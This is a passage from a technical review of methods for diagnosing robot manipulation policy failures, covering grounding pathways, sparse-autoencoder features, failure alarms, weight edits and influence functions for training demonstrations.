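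Each half of the correction also helps by itself. In a smaller comparison with 200 episodes per version, the unmodified policy reached the object 42 times. Removing the direct contribution brought this to 75, amplifying the grounding contribution brought it to 89, and doing both brought it to 105.

The averages hide large differences between objects. With PSG, reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 out of 50, but the arm never reached the BBQ sauce, the ketchup or the salad dressing with or without it. The diagnosis showed that the BBQ sauce's own name drew less attention to it than another object's name did, so PSG had little correct grounding to amplify. For four other objects, the object's own name drew the most attention to it, and PSG added 21 to 36 reaches out of 50. Applied to π0, PSG produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes and no successes.

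This is a good but limited test, because the diagnosis predicted where the correction would fail as well as where it would work. The comparison of names covers only five objects. The correction also uses nearly the same cuts as the diagnosis, in the same simulator, so it isn't independent evidence. Reaching the object also doesn't ensure that the policy completes the task. With PSG, the arm reached the orange juice in all 50 episodes but got it into the basket in seven.

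When the researchers moved objects more than 30 centimetres in the Goal scenes, PSG raised the reaching rate from 24% to 50%. Replacing v_g with a push towards the object's true position raised it to 81%. At these distances, the policy's own signal is often too weak or inaccurate, even after amplification.

### The instruction as a lookup key

Chen and colleagues explain the same failures in a different way. In their model, an instruction works like a key that retrieves a familiar movement:

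k(ℓ) = argminⱼ d(f(ℓ), f(ℓⱼ))

The policy represents the instruction ℓ as f(ℓ), finds the training instruction ℓⱼ with the closest representation, and carries out the movement paired with ℓⱼ in training. Visual input then adjusts that movement but doesn't affect which movement is chosen.

They tested this by changing scenes and instructions and having a person label what π0.5 did in 381 runs. In 69% of runs, it repeated the original task, did another task from training or combined parts of familiar tasks. In 27% it did, or nearly did, what the changed task required, and in 4% it did nothing coherent. A second person labelled 117 of the runs and mostly agreed with the first on whether the behaviour was familiar (κ = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement).

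The runs with moved objects show that the policy used vision. When the researchers shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When they swapped the target with another object, the arm carried on with its original behaviour in 25 of 30. In nine further runs they did both, putting the wrong object 10 centimetres from the target's usual place, and the arm picked it up all nine times. The arm can't have been replaying fixed coordinates, although Zhou and colleagues' description of memorised action sequences might suggest that it was.

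To connect these choices with the network's internal state, they took 45 runs in which a changed instruction had made the arm do some other task from training. For each run, they computed the state that the action tokens read, first with the changed instruction and then with each of the ten training instructions on the same image. They ranked the training instructions by how similar their states were to the first one. The task the arm had done came first in 34 of the 45 runs. It came first in only 22 when they ranked the instructions by words shared with the changed one, so the state predicts what the arm will do better than the wording does.

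They also replaced the state during a run with one from a different task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none without the replacement, but it never completed that task. The replacement included the other task's starting image, so the policy no longer received an image of its current surroundings, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to the instruction alone. They then tested single predictions, changing only the instruction and keeping the image. The predicted movement shifted more towards the new instruction's task than towards other tasks (a cosine similarity of 0.44 compared with 0.18).

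The two groups are studying the same failure. With swapped objects, Chen and colleagues measured success rates for π0.5 of 18.2% in the Object group and 34.2% in the Goal group, and Zhang and colleagues measured 16.6% and 33.2%. Both find that the instruction affects what π0.5 does, but often leads the arm to something familiar instead of the named object.

The two accounts differ over whether the object's true location affects the policy's choice of movement. In Chen and colleagues' lookup model it does not, and vision only helps the arm with whatever is near the familiar place. Zhang and colleagues find a second signal that does lead to the named object but is usually overridden. Chen and colleagues' experiments could not have revealed this conflict, because the state they compared and replaced contains both image and instruction tokens and so mixes the two pathways. Their lookup model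 is also an idealisation, and they acknowledge that the real state depends on both vision and language. The model may be close to the truth for the BBQ sauce, but for the soup or the orange juice it leaves out the signal that PSG amplifies.

The lookup model also makes the two shortcuts harder to tell apart. When Chen and colleagues changed the destination in a group of tasks called Spatial, the arm kept to the original destination in all 30 runs. It might have been following the scene, or it might have matched the new instruction to the most similar one from training, which was the original. Zhang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using instructions that occur word for word in the training data. A lookup by instruction should then find the requested task, but OpenVLA-OFT stayed with the scene's usual task in all 100 episodes, so it can't have been relying on such a lookup.

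The groups also propose different repairs. Chen and colleagues argue that the training data never required the policy to look for the object, so they add demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different movements in different scenes. They tried this on a real UR5e arm with 400 demonstrations per policy. When all the demonstrations came from one layout, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. With four layouts it succeeded in 30, and in 35 when training also presented matching demonstrations from different layouts together. The gain is large, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, since varied layouts should help in either case.

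### What the attention map would have suggested

The attention map for the wine bottle would probably mislead an engineer who had no other evidence. After the bottle moves, attention from its name goes to the new position, but the arm goes to the old one. She would probably conclude that the policy had located the bottle correctly and look for the fault in how it controls the arm. But cutting the direct pathway, with the same trained weights, more than doubled how often the arm reached moved objects, so the arm was capable of going to the new position.

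The attention map she looked at covers only the image patches, but much of the failure came from the instruction tokens. Even for the patches, the map shows only the attention weights αᵢⱼ, not what information Vⱼ carries or what later layers do with it.

Looking at attention from the action tokens instead of the name wouldn't have helped much. Cutting the grounding pathway reduced their attention to the moved object to 0.54 times its usual value in the median episode, which fits the loss of reaches. But cutting the direct pathway left that attention almost unchanged, at 1.04 times its usual value, while reaches rose from 29 to 64. Someone comparing the attention maps before and after that cut would have expected the arm to behave as before.

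In the second test, π0.5 was asked for a different object in a familiar scene. Its name attention was 4.5 times the image average on the requested object and 2.3 times on the object at its training place, but the gripper first closed on the requested object in only 2 of 200 episodes.

Weak attention to a moved object can also be misleading, because the policy may still reach the object. π0's name attention doesn't follow moved objects, but in the Goal scenes π0 reached 42.5% of objects that had moved less than 20 centimetres, and none that had moved farther. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an arm already close to an object can correct its course by sight, without having found the object by name.

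## Naming the internal features that precede a failure

The information that an attention map leaves out is hard to read from the network's activations. For each token, a layer of OpenVLA produces a vector of 4,096 numbers, and no single number stands for a fact such as "the gripper is holding the bowl". The network represents more facts than the vector has numbers by using overlapping directions in the activations, one for each fact, which researchers call superposition.

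A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping directions. Much of the work on it concerns language models. *Llama Scope* (2024), for example, extracts millions of features from a model with eight billion parameters. Given an activation vector x, the autoencoder calculates how strongly each internal feature i is on, then rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

αᵢ(x) = γᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

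x̂ = c + Σᵢ αᵢ(x)uᵢ

Here αᵢ is the strength of feature i and uᵢ is its direction, which has length 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely off. The other symbols are numbers that the autoencoder learns from recorded activations, without labels, by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ(x)

The left term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The right term penalises active features, which keeps most of them at zero.

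In an invented example, activations have two coordinates and the policy represents three facts:

| Internal feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Gripper near the bowl | (1, 0) |
| Gripper closing next | (0, 1) |
| Bowl grasped | (0.6, 0.8) |

Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6). This equals 1.2 times "near the bowl" plus 1.6 times "closing next", and it also equals 2 times "bowl grasped". The penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the single feature, so training pushes the autoencoder towards "bowl grasped". An autoencoder can compute this representation by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and then subtracting 1.6 from each. Only the last result, 0.4, is above zero, and multiplying it by a scale γ of 5 gives 2.

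But the autoencoder's preference for few features is an assumption. If the policy had represented the gripper as both near the bowl and about to close, the activation could have been the same, and the autoencoder would have wrongly identified a grasp.

### Names that have to hold in new episodes

Ahmed and colleagues use sparse autoencoders in MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), the method behind the earlier example of a gripper that closes short of a bowl. Their autoencoder for OpenVLA has 16,384 features, of which about 50 are active for each token. It processes each token separately, so a feature active at an action token can mean something different from one active at an image patch.

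Before looking at any activations, they fix a list of concepts. State concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped". Decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator supplies the truth about each concept at every frame. A feature fires when its strength exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest value it reached in training. They then calculate

precision = (firings during which the concept is true) / (all firings)

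recall = (firings during which the concept is true) / (all cases in which the concept is true)

Suppose a feature fires 200 times, and the gripper closes next in 190 of those cases and in 1,000 cases altogether. The precision is 0.95 and the recall is 0.19. MIND requires a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 firings, and names the feature after the qualifying concept with the highest recall. The name counts only if it meets the same limits in new episodes, with firings in at least five episodes and no more than half of the firings from any one episode.

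For OpenVLA, the new episodes came from eight unused starting states and an unused task. Feature names for both states and decisions remained valid in these episodes. No names remained valid when Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to single neurons, raw coordinates, random directions, or an autoencoder fitted to an untrained copy of OpenVLA. The autoencoders' advantage was smaller for π0.5, where they gave 42 to 53 valid concepts per simulated task and raw coordinates gave 13 to 16.

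### An early decision or a misjudged position

In Ahmed and colleagues' example of the early closure, the features for approaching the bowl, closing next and going down next are on, while those for being near the bowl, having grasped it and having lifted it are off. If the feature for being near the bowl had also been on, that would suggest the policy had misjudged the bowl's position.

Diagnosing an early closure depends on a feature being off, which is weak evidence. With a recall of 0.05, a feature can be named "near the bowl" and still be off in 95% of the cases where the gripper is near it. Several features may share a name and together cover more cases, but the rule doesn't require this. The information could also be in the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which is 22% of the variance from new starting states on the Spatial tasks.

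A real failure of OpenVLA with a black bowl was less clear than the illustration. The policy called for the gripper to close five times, but no feature for a grasped bowl activated. The feature for a lifted bowl was nevertheless active from step 60 to step 79. A robot arm doesn't normally lift a bowl it hasn't grasped, so either one of these features did not match the scene or the policy's representation was inconsistent, and the record doesn't show which.

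### Clamping a feature while the arm moves

A feature's name describes when the feature is active, but doesn't establish that the policy uses it. To test whether a feature affects the policy's decisions, Ahmed and colleagues clamp it, fixing its strength at 1.5 times its largest value in training at every step of a run. If the policy uses a feature named "move up" to control the arm, clamping that feature should make the arm go up.

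On OpenVLA, clamping the named feature made the arm move in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. For those 12, at most 25% of the arm's steps went in that direction before clamping, and at least 92% did with the clamp. Clamping other features, or adding a random direction of the same size, raised the share by no more than 8 percentage points. The two exceptions were moving down in two of the three task groups, where the share rose from 34% to 68% and from 35% to 54%. It reached 100% when the researchers used the combined direction of all the features with that name. The 14 concepts cover seven different movements, because the same movement in different task groups counts as a separate concept.

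π0.5 gave a stranger result. Clamping the feature for moving in the positive x direction lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while clamping random features left it at 48%. Ahmed and colleagues don't consider the name wrong. They found that directions which predict a decision point slightly against the direction that causes it, even when they fit the predictive direction with labels instead of an autoencoder. So the feature does accompany movements in the positive direction, but strengthening it pushes the arm the other way. Someone who saw it active just before a collision might turn it down and make the collision more likely.

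The clamps also barely test the diagnosis of the early closure. All 14 concepts are arm movements, so none covers closing the gripper or being near the bowl. And because a clamp sets a feature to a strength beyond any it reached in training, it shows that the feature can drive the arm but not that it did so in a particular failure.

### An alarm that uses the named features

MIND's alarm uses five numbers for each named feature: whether it is on now, how much of the time it was on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has been switching on and off. If z is the list of all these numbers, the alarm's score is

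s = w·z + w₀

where w contains the learned weights. MIND raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. Subtracting the score of an average successful frame, s̄, gives one term for each number:

s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

For example, suppose the feature for a grasped bowl is normally on 60% of the time but has been off throughout, and its weight is −2. It contributes −2 × (0 − 0.6) = 1.2. If the closing feature has been on 50% of the time instead of the usual 10%, with a weight of 1.5, it contributes 0.6. These terms add up exactly to the rise in the score, but they don't explain the failure. MIND adds the terms for each concept and ranks the concepts. It then passes the largest, with a record of when each one was on, to a language model, which writes a short note.

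Ahmed and colleagues compared this alarm with one that uses the full (dense) activations, to see whether relying on named features makes detection worse. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random failed episode gets a higher score than a random successful one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The table gives the false alarm rate on successful episodes in brackets. The researchers tested a third VLA, LingBot-VLA, in a different simulator.

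| Policy and task | Named features | Dense activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, physical arm, pot and lid | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
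| π0.5, physical arm, stacking cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

Named features detect failures about as well as dense activations do. For π0.5 in simulation, they halved the false alarm rate, but this meant only about three false alarms instead of five in 88 successful episodes. They also detected 99% of failures instead of 95%, with a median delay of 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25.

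The scores for lifting the pot are low because the researchers scored only the opening frames of each episode, and most of the pot failures happened later. They limited the scoring this way because failed episodes in that simulator run to the time limit, so the alarm could otherwise have scored well just by detecting long episodes. On the physical arm, the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little of the failure to detect. The uncertainty intervals for both physical tasks include chance performance.

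### Which shifts the tests included

Ahmed and colleagues tested π0.5 in simulation by moving objects up to about 13 centimetres and turning them up to 45 degrees, and 30% of the attempts failed. They tested OpenVLA from new starting states and on a new task, and LingBot-VLA on lifting a pot under varying camera distances and lighting. All 14 failures with the cups came from a single arrangement of the objects.

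The MIND paper describes no tests in which two objects swap places. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, this was the change that most clearly sent π0.5 to an object's old position. MIND might still raise an alarm after a swap, since the arm would fail to grasp the right object. But its concepts describe the arm's movements, the phase of the task, and what the robot touches or carries. None of them stands for "repeating a movement from training" or "steering by the vase", so neither could appear in the explanation as the cause.

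### Checking the explanations

Ahmed and colleagues checked the explanations in three ways. They refitted the alarm 20 times on resampled data, and the top concept stayed among the three largest in a median of 90–95% of the refits. They asked the language model about the grasp, the hold, the placing and the motion, and on OpenVLA 85–89% of its answers matched MIND's record. They also compared the failure type in the note with what happened in the simulator.

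The notes did badly on this last check. They gave the right failure type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and a third of π0.5 failures. A mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well, so a better language model would probably not help much. On the physical arm, the notes were right for three of the eight lid failures that the researchers could score. The usual mistake was to confuse a lid that the hand never grasped with one that it failed to place, because features for holding the lid sometimes fired when the hand wasn't holding it.

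The gap between detecting failures and explaining them was largest in OpenVLA's Spatial group, which includes the black bowl. The alarm separated failures from successes almost perfectly there, but the failure type in the notes was correct for only 2 of 19 failures. Even a correct type would not have been enough to explain a failure, because "never grasped" fits both an early decision to close the gripper and a misjudged position, and the simulator can't show which of these happened inside the policy.

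### Are most features memorised?

An alarm built on named features depends on each feature meaning the same thing from one episode to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found that most features don't meet this condition. They class a feature as general if it responds to the same kind of event in many different episodes, and as memorised if it belongs to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task. They classed 98.4% of features as memorised in one layer of the π0.5 model trained on LIBERO. The figure was 94.9% for the version trained on the more varied DROID data and 99.5% for OpenVLA.

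Strengthening some of the few general features had clear effects. When the researchers strengthened a feature that is normally active just before a grasp, the arm hovered above the object without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination.

To classify thousands of features, they labelled 30 by hand and fitted a formula to them. For LIBERO it is

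P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

where σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The letter o stands for how often the feature switches on in an episode where it is active, c for the share of episodes in which it is active, a for its typical peak strength, and r for how long it stays on, as a fraction of the episode.

The formula works poorly for events that happen once per episode. One feature comes on at the start of 73% of episodes, apparently whenever the arm is in its home position. Its values are o = 1, c = 0.732, a = 0.037 and r = 0.127, which give a probability of about 0.27, so the formula classes it as memorised. Even if it came on in every episode, the probability would be only about 0.37. Swann and colleagues use this feature to show that their percentages probably understate how many features are general, and they rely more on the comparison between datasets.

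Ahmed and colleagues object that the result depends on how one fits the autoencoder and names its features. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before fitting their autoencoder. A feature with a strength of 8 at one token out of 800 adds only 0.01 to that average. Most tokens are image patches, so the average probably reflects the background more than the gripper's next move, and the background hardly changes during an episode. Swann and colleagues also labelled their examples by inspection, while MIND tests each name on new episodes.

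The objection is plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test it directly, which would require applying MIND's naming rule to an autoencoder fitted on averaged tokens. Swann and colleagues tried keeping the words separate, with one averaged vector for each camera, and found the resulting features generally less interpretable.

MIND's figures don't show that most features are general, either. For OpenVLA, between 28 and 59 features per task group kept their names in episodes with new starting states, counting only names that apply at a single token. That is less than 0.4% of the 16,384 features, close to the 0.45% that Swann and colleagues class as general. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a general feature gets no name if its meaning is missing from the concept list. The share is higher for π0.5, where MIND's alarm uses 4,425 of about 37,000 features, or 12%, but these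 features were counted before their names were tested on new episodes.

The two papers therefore disagree mostly because they address different questions. MIND shows that a useful number of features keep their meaning in similar new episodes, while Swann and colleagues ask what most features do. For a policy that fails after an object moves, the memorised features may matter more. Swann and colleagues suggest monitoring them to warn a user when the policy is following a memorised movement, but they haven't built such a monitor. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) keeps their four measures, adds three more and separately analyses features for current images, imagined future images and actions.

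### Editing the policy to test a diagnosis

If a diagnosis has found the faulty computation, changing that computation should repair the policy. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) tested what people or AI systems can fix in the policy π0.5 by editing its weights without further training. The policy had never trained on their simulated tasks.

Seven copies of Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, each received one failing task. Each copy could inspect activations, replay recorded decisions with a different instruction, and try at most two edits to the policy in practice runs. It then submitted either an edit or the unchanged policy.

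| Task | Submission | Successes in 64 new episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cube, then the banana, in the bowl | Edit | 11 → 27 |
| Pick up the eyeglasses | Edit | 18 → 27 |
| Put the mustard in the left bin | Edit | 8 → 11 |
| Put the cube to the left of the bowl | Unchanged policy | – |
| Stack three cubes | Unchanged policy | – |
| Stack the yellow block on the red one | Unchanged policy | – |
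| Pick up a flat box | Unchanged policy | – |

Only the improvement with the cube and banana was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The policy's results vary a lot even without an edit. On one task, the unchanged policy succeeded in 14 of 16 episodes and then, from the same starting states, in 8 of 16. Abbas and Seraj estimate that a comparison with 64 pairs of runs can reliably detect a change of about 19 percentage points, which is larger than the 14-point gain with the eyeglasses.

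In the cube task, the arm picked up the cube and dropped it before reaching the bowl. The editor replayed 16 of these drops with the instruction "Put the cube in the bowl", and the policy kept hold of the cube in all 16. The images and the robot's state were the same, so the instruction must have made the difference. The editor then changed 1,024 numbers in the last layer so that the gripper would stay closed in situations like these.

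Abbas and Seraj had made the same diagnosis and built a different edit. They recorded what each layer of the vision-language model adds to its activations under the original instruction and under a clearer one, "Put the cube in the bowl then put the banana in the bowl". They then changed the weights of each layer by

ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V

Each row of K is an input that the layer receives under the original instruction, and the matching row of V is the change needed in the layer's output to match its output under the clearer instruction. If there is only one input k, with desired change v, the formula becomes kᵀv / (‖k‖² + λ). The layer's output for k then changes by almost exactly v, and its output for any input at right angles to k stays the same.

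With the original instruction, this edit raised the number of successful episodes from 27 to 106 out of 128 new ones. On half of those episodes, the policy succeeded 9 times with an edit of the same size in random directions and 13 times with no edit. The edit also helped on two other tasks, picking up the eyeglasses and putting the cube to the left of the bowl.

However, a successful edit doesn't prove that the fault was where the edit was made. In a later comparison on the same 64 episodes, the policy succeeded 5 times unedited, 30 times with the last-layer edit and 55 times with the vision-language edit. The last-layer edit helped even though it only overrode the decision to let go and didn't correct the misread instruction. It did not help with the eyeglasses or with putting the cube to the left of the bowl. Abbas and Seraj have better grounds for placing the fault in how the policy reads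 the instruction, because the vision-language edit worked best and carried over to other tasks. Even so, they hadn't predicted which tasks would benefit, and the policy never succeeded at putting the cube to the right of the bowl, with or without that edit.

When the policy confused the yellow block with a Rubik's cube that had a yellow face, knowing what it represented was not enough to repair it. The vision-language model distinguished the two objects clearly, but the part of the network that generates actions hardly used the difference. Three edits amplified this difference, and each succeeded in 21 of 64 episodes, compared with 28 for the unedited policy. Amplifying an underused signal had helped π0.5 reach some moved objects in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but here it also suppressed the useful behavior of backing away from the wrong object after touching it.

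### Why a contributing feature may not be the cause

MIND's alarm is trained mainly on frames after the failure has begun. Ahmed and colleagues set the start of a failure at the earlier of two times, the robot's last drop of the object or the point by which 90% of successful attempts had reached a stage that the failed attempt never reaches. They leave the earlier frames of failed episodes out of the training data. A feature for a grasped bowl can therefore contribute a lot to the alarm because the robot isn't holding the bowl, which is the failure itself and not its cause. In the black bowl episode, the alarm came 32 steps after the failure began. The largest contribution, 32% of the evidence, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame. Similarly, a feature for the coffee cup being over the keyboard would help an alarm detect the failure without explaining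 why the arm went there.

Abbas and Seraj found a feature that accompanied a failure without causing it. The feature was a direction in the image tokens that tracked whether the instruction made the policy treat the cube or the banana as its target. When they shifted the activations along this direction, the policy still let go in all 21 recorded cases, even though the direction had looked like the source of the early drops.

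Even a feature that controls a wrong decision may not cause the task to fail. After the main study, the editor for stacking three cubes got more time and built an edit that stopped the empty gripper from closing above the stack. In 32 practice episodes, these mistaken closures fell from 73 to 5, but successes rose only from 16 to 17. In 64 new episodes, successes rose from 35 to 39, which is within normal variation. The arm now reached the third cube more often but still couldn't place it.

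A direct test for the gripper that closes short of the bowl would be to rerun the failed attempts with the closing feature held off until the gripper reaches the bowl. If the arm then picks up the bowl, the feature's early activation was a cause. If the gripper closes in the right place and still misses, something else is also wrong. Ahmed and colleagues clamped features to move the arm, but they didn't try clamping them to rescue failed attempts.

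## Tracing a failure to training demonstrations

If such a test confirms that the gripper closed too early, the engineer may want to know which demonstrations caused this. She could leave out each demonstration in turn, retrain the policy, and check whether the gripper still closes early. With 120 demonstrations, that means 120 training runs. Influence functions estimate the results of all these experiments from one trained policy.

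### The effect of a single training example

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ)

Suppose one example z gets a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + εℓ(z, θ) instead. The best parameters then shift slightly, at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ)

The negative gradient −∇ℓ is the direction in which z alone would move the parameters. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and its inverse adjusts that direction for how firmly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place. If f is any outcome that depends on the parameters, the influence of z on f is

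Ψ(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Removing z changes its weight by −1/n, so the estimated change in f is −Ψ(z)/n.

In an invented example, a robot carries coffee past a laptop in four demonstrations, at distances of 30, 30, 30 and 10 centimetres. The policy is a single number θ, the distance to keep from the laptop, and the loss is ½(θ − zᵢ)². Training sets θ to the average, 25. H is 1, and the gradient for the fourth demonstration is 25 − 10 = 15. If f is the distance itself, the influence of that demonstration is −15, and removing it should add 15/4 = 3.75 centimetres. Retraining without it adds 5. The estimate is off because the formula is exact only for tiny changes in weight, and removing one demonstration out of four is a large change. With 100 demonstrations, the error would be about 1%.

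### From predictions to success

Outside robotics, f is usually the loss on a test example, but a low loss doesn't ensure that a policy succeeds. *CUPID* therefore sets f to the policy's average return J, where a run's return R is 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails.

The difficulty is the gradient of J. Success depends on friction, weight and much else in the scene, and nobody has a formula for those. But the parameters affect a run only through the actions the policy chooses, so a standard result from reinforcement learning gives

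∇J = E[R(τ) Σ ∇log π(a′|s′)]

where τ is a run and the sum covers its states s′ and actions a′. Substituting this for ∇f gives the influence of a whole demonstration ξ on the policy's success:

Ψ(ξ) = E[(R(τ)/T) Σ₍s′,a′₎ Σ₍s,a₎ Ψₐ((s′,a′), (s,a))]

Ψₐ((s′,a′), (s,a)) = −∇log π(a′|s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s,a)

The inner sum covers the recorded steps (s,a) of the demonstration, and T is the number of steps. Ψₐ estimates how much the log-probability of one action in the run would rise if one recorded step were given more weight in training. A demonstration's score therefore rises when it makes the actions in successful runs more likely, and falls when it does the same for failed runs. To repair a dataset, the researchers remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrain.

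Every action in a failed run counts against the demonstrations that influenced it, even a correct reach towards the shelf. The resulting noise in the scores averages out only over many runs.

### Approximations for a deep network

For a network with millions of parameters, H would have trillions of entries. CUPID uses TRAK, which compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers by random projection and approximates H from products of gradients. TRAK normally averages its scores over several separately trained networks, because training on the same data can give different results, but CUPID used only one network to save computing time. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with deep networks.

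They applied it to diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action step by step and don't provide a log-probability for that action. The natural substitute is the training loss, which is the error in predicting the noise, but the recorded steps it ranked as most influential rarely resembled the situations the robot was in. They then replaced both the log-probability and the loss with the squared size of the predicted noise. This quantity doesn't compare the prediction with the true noise, but earlier work on image generators had found that it predicts the effect of removing training data better than the loss does.

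After so many substitutions, a score is useful for ranking demonstrations but not for predicting how many percentage points the policy will gain if some are removed. Only retraining without them can verify that gain.

### The stacked book

In the Bookshelf experiment, a physical arm has to take a particular book off a shelf. If the book is alone, the arm can pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, the arm has to pull vertically so that the other one doesn't fall. The 120 demonstrations were divided as follows:

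| Scene and correct pull | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

The stacked book always determines the right pull, but a policy can get most of the demonstrations right from the background alone, so it may learn to rely on the background instead. The tests used a white background and varied the number and position of irrelevant books. The original policy succeeded in 44% of runs. It often pulled horizontally when there was a book on top, causing that book to fall.

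An earlier method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish states in successful runs from states in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations that look like success. The classifier could not use the background to tell them apart, because it was white in every test run. It could use whether the book was stacked, since a horizontal pull works on a book standing alone but fails on one with another on top. According to *CUPID*, the classifier appears to have associated stacked books with failure for this reason. Filtering with such a classifier tends to remove demonstrations with stacked books, including the 20 that show the correct pull against a white background, and so strengthens the shortcut.

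Influence scores depend on which demonstrations made the failed action more likely. That action was a horizontal pull against white, so demonstrations of horizontal pulls against white received the low scores.

The researchers removed half of the demonstrations by each method and retrained:

| How they chose what to remove | Success in 25 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 44% |
| At random | 48% |
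| Demo-SCORE | 44% |
| DemInf, which favours varied but predictable demonstrations | 36% |
| Influence combined with a quality score | 20% |
| Influence alone (CUPID) | 84% |
| By hand, knowing the shortcut | 96% |

Removing demonstrations at random barely helped, so the gain did not come from having less data. DemInf and the quality score made the policy worse because they favour consistent movements, and the horizontal pulls varied less than the vertical ones.

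The horizontal demonstrations were sound, and the robot needs some of them to learn how to handle a book standing alone. But their scores depend on the mix of test scenes. Suppose a horizontal demonstration raises the likelihood of every horizontal pull by the same amount. In 25 runs with 14 failed horizontal pulls and 11 successful ones, its score is proportional to 11 − 14 = −3. If the tests had included more books standing alone, with 20 successes and 5 failures, its score would be proportional to 20 − 5 = +15. The researchers would then have kept the demonstration, even though the policy relied on the background just as much.

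The rise to 84% also doesn't prove that the background was the cue. Removing horizontal pulls makes vertical pulls a larger share of the data, which could help with stacked books even if the policy ignored the background. A more direct test would be to put a dark background behind the stacked book and run the original policy again.

### A cause the camera cannot record

In the TuckBox experiment, the arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations it slid the bin all the way, and in 40 it first picked the bin up and put it down in front of the shelf. For the tests, the researchers redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time.

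Using CUPID to remove about two thirds of the demonstrations raised success to 84%, and using it to choose which new demonstrations to add to a smaller set raised success to 88%. Choosing by hand gave 88% and 92%, respectively. Removing the same number at random already gave 44%, perhaps because a policy trained on less data mixes the two strategies more.

The bin looked the same after its weight changed, so scoring regions of the image could not have identified the cause. CUPID linked the failures to demonstrations of sliding, but somebody would still have had to push the bin to discover the change in weight.

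Demo-SCORE could not run because it needs both successes and failures. In practice, CUPID can rank demonstrations using only failures, but its exact formula would not give a useful ranking. If a policy always fails, giving one demonstration slightly more weight leaves it failing, so J stays at −1 and every true influence is zero. The useful ranking must therefore come from CUPID's approximations. The substitute for the log-probability probably acts as a measure of similarity, so that demonstrations that affect the network in the same way as the failed slides get the lowest scores.

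If so, the ranking shows which demonstrations did not lead to sliding, but not whether their strategy works. Demonstrations of a third strategy could have ranked as high as those of picking it up, even if that strategy also failed with the altered bin.

### What the low-ranked demonstrations share

After ranking the demonstrations, the engineer still has to watch many recordings. In Bookshelf, the lowest-ranked recordings all show a horizontal pull, a white background and a book standing alone. No demonstration shows a horizontal pull against a dark background, so she couldn't separate these properties by comparing recordings. The researchers knew which property to suspect because they had built the correlation into the data. Agia lists interpreting what influential demonstrations have in common as future work.

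Removing demonstrations would not help the coffee arm, because the vase stands beside the laptop in all of them. In Bookshelf, the retraining data included 20 vertical pulls against white, which contradicted the shortcut.

Another approach starts with a named internal feature and looks for the training data in which it is active. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) does this with a variant of the sparse autoencoder in which each feature covers several directions instead of one. One feature in π0.5 was active when the arm recovered from a failed grasp. The researchers located moments in the DROID data where this feature was strongly active and excluded the actions around them, 1.38% of the training tokens, from training. They compared this with excluding the same amount of data chosen in other ways.

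To test the retrained policies, they closed the gripper by hand before it reached the object and timed how long the policy took to reopen it:

| Actions ignored in training | Time to reopen (15 trials) | Success without interference (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 s | 90% |
| Random | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Chosen by influence | 5.74 s | 100% |
| Chosen by the named feature | 12.93 s | 100% |

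(The text of the paper gives 1.89 seconds without the change and 14.25 with the named feature, from five trials.)

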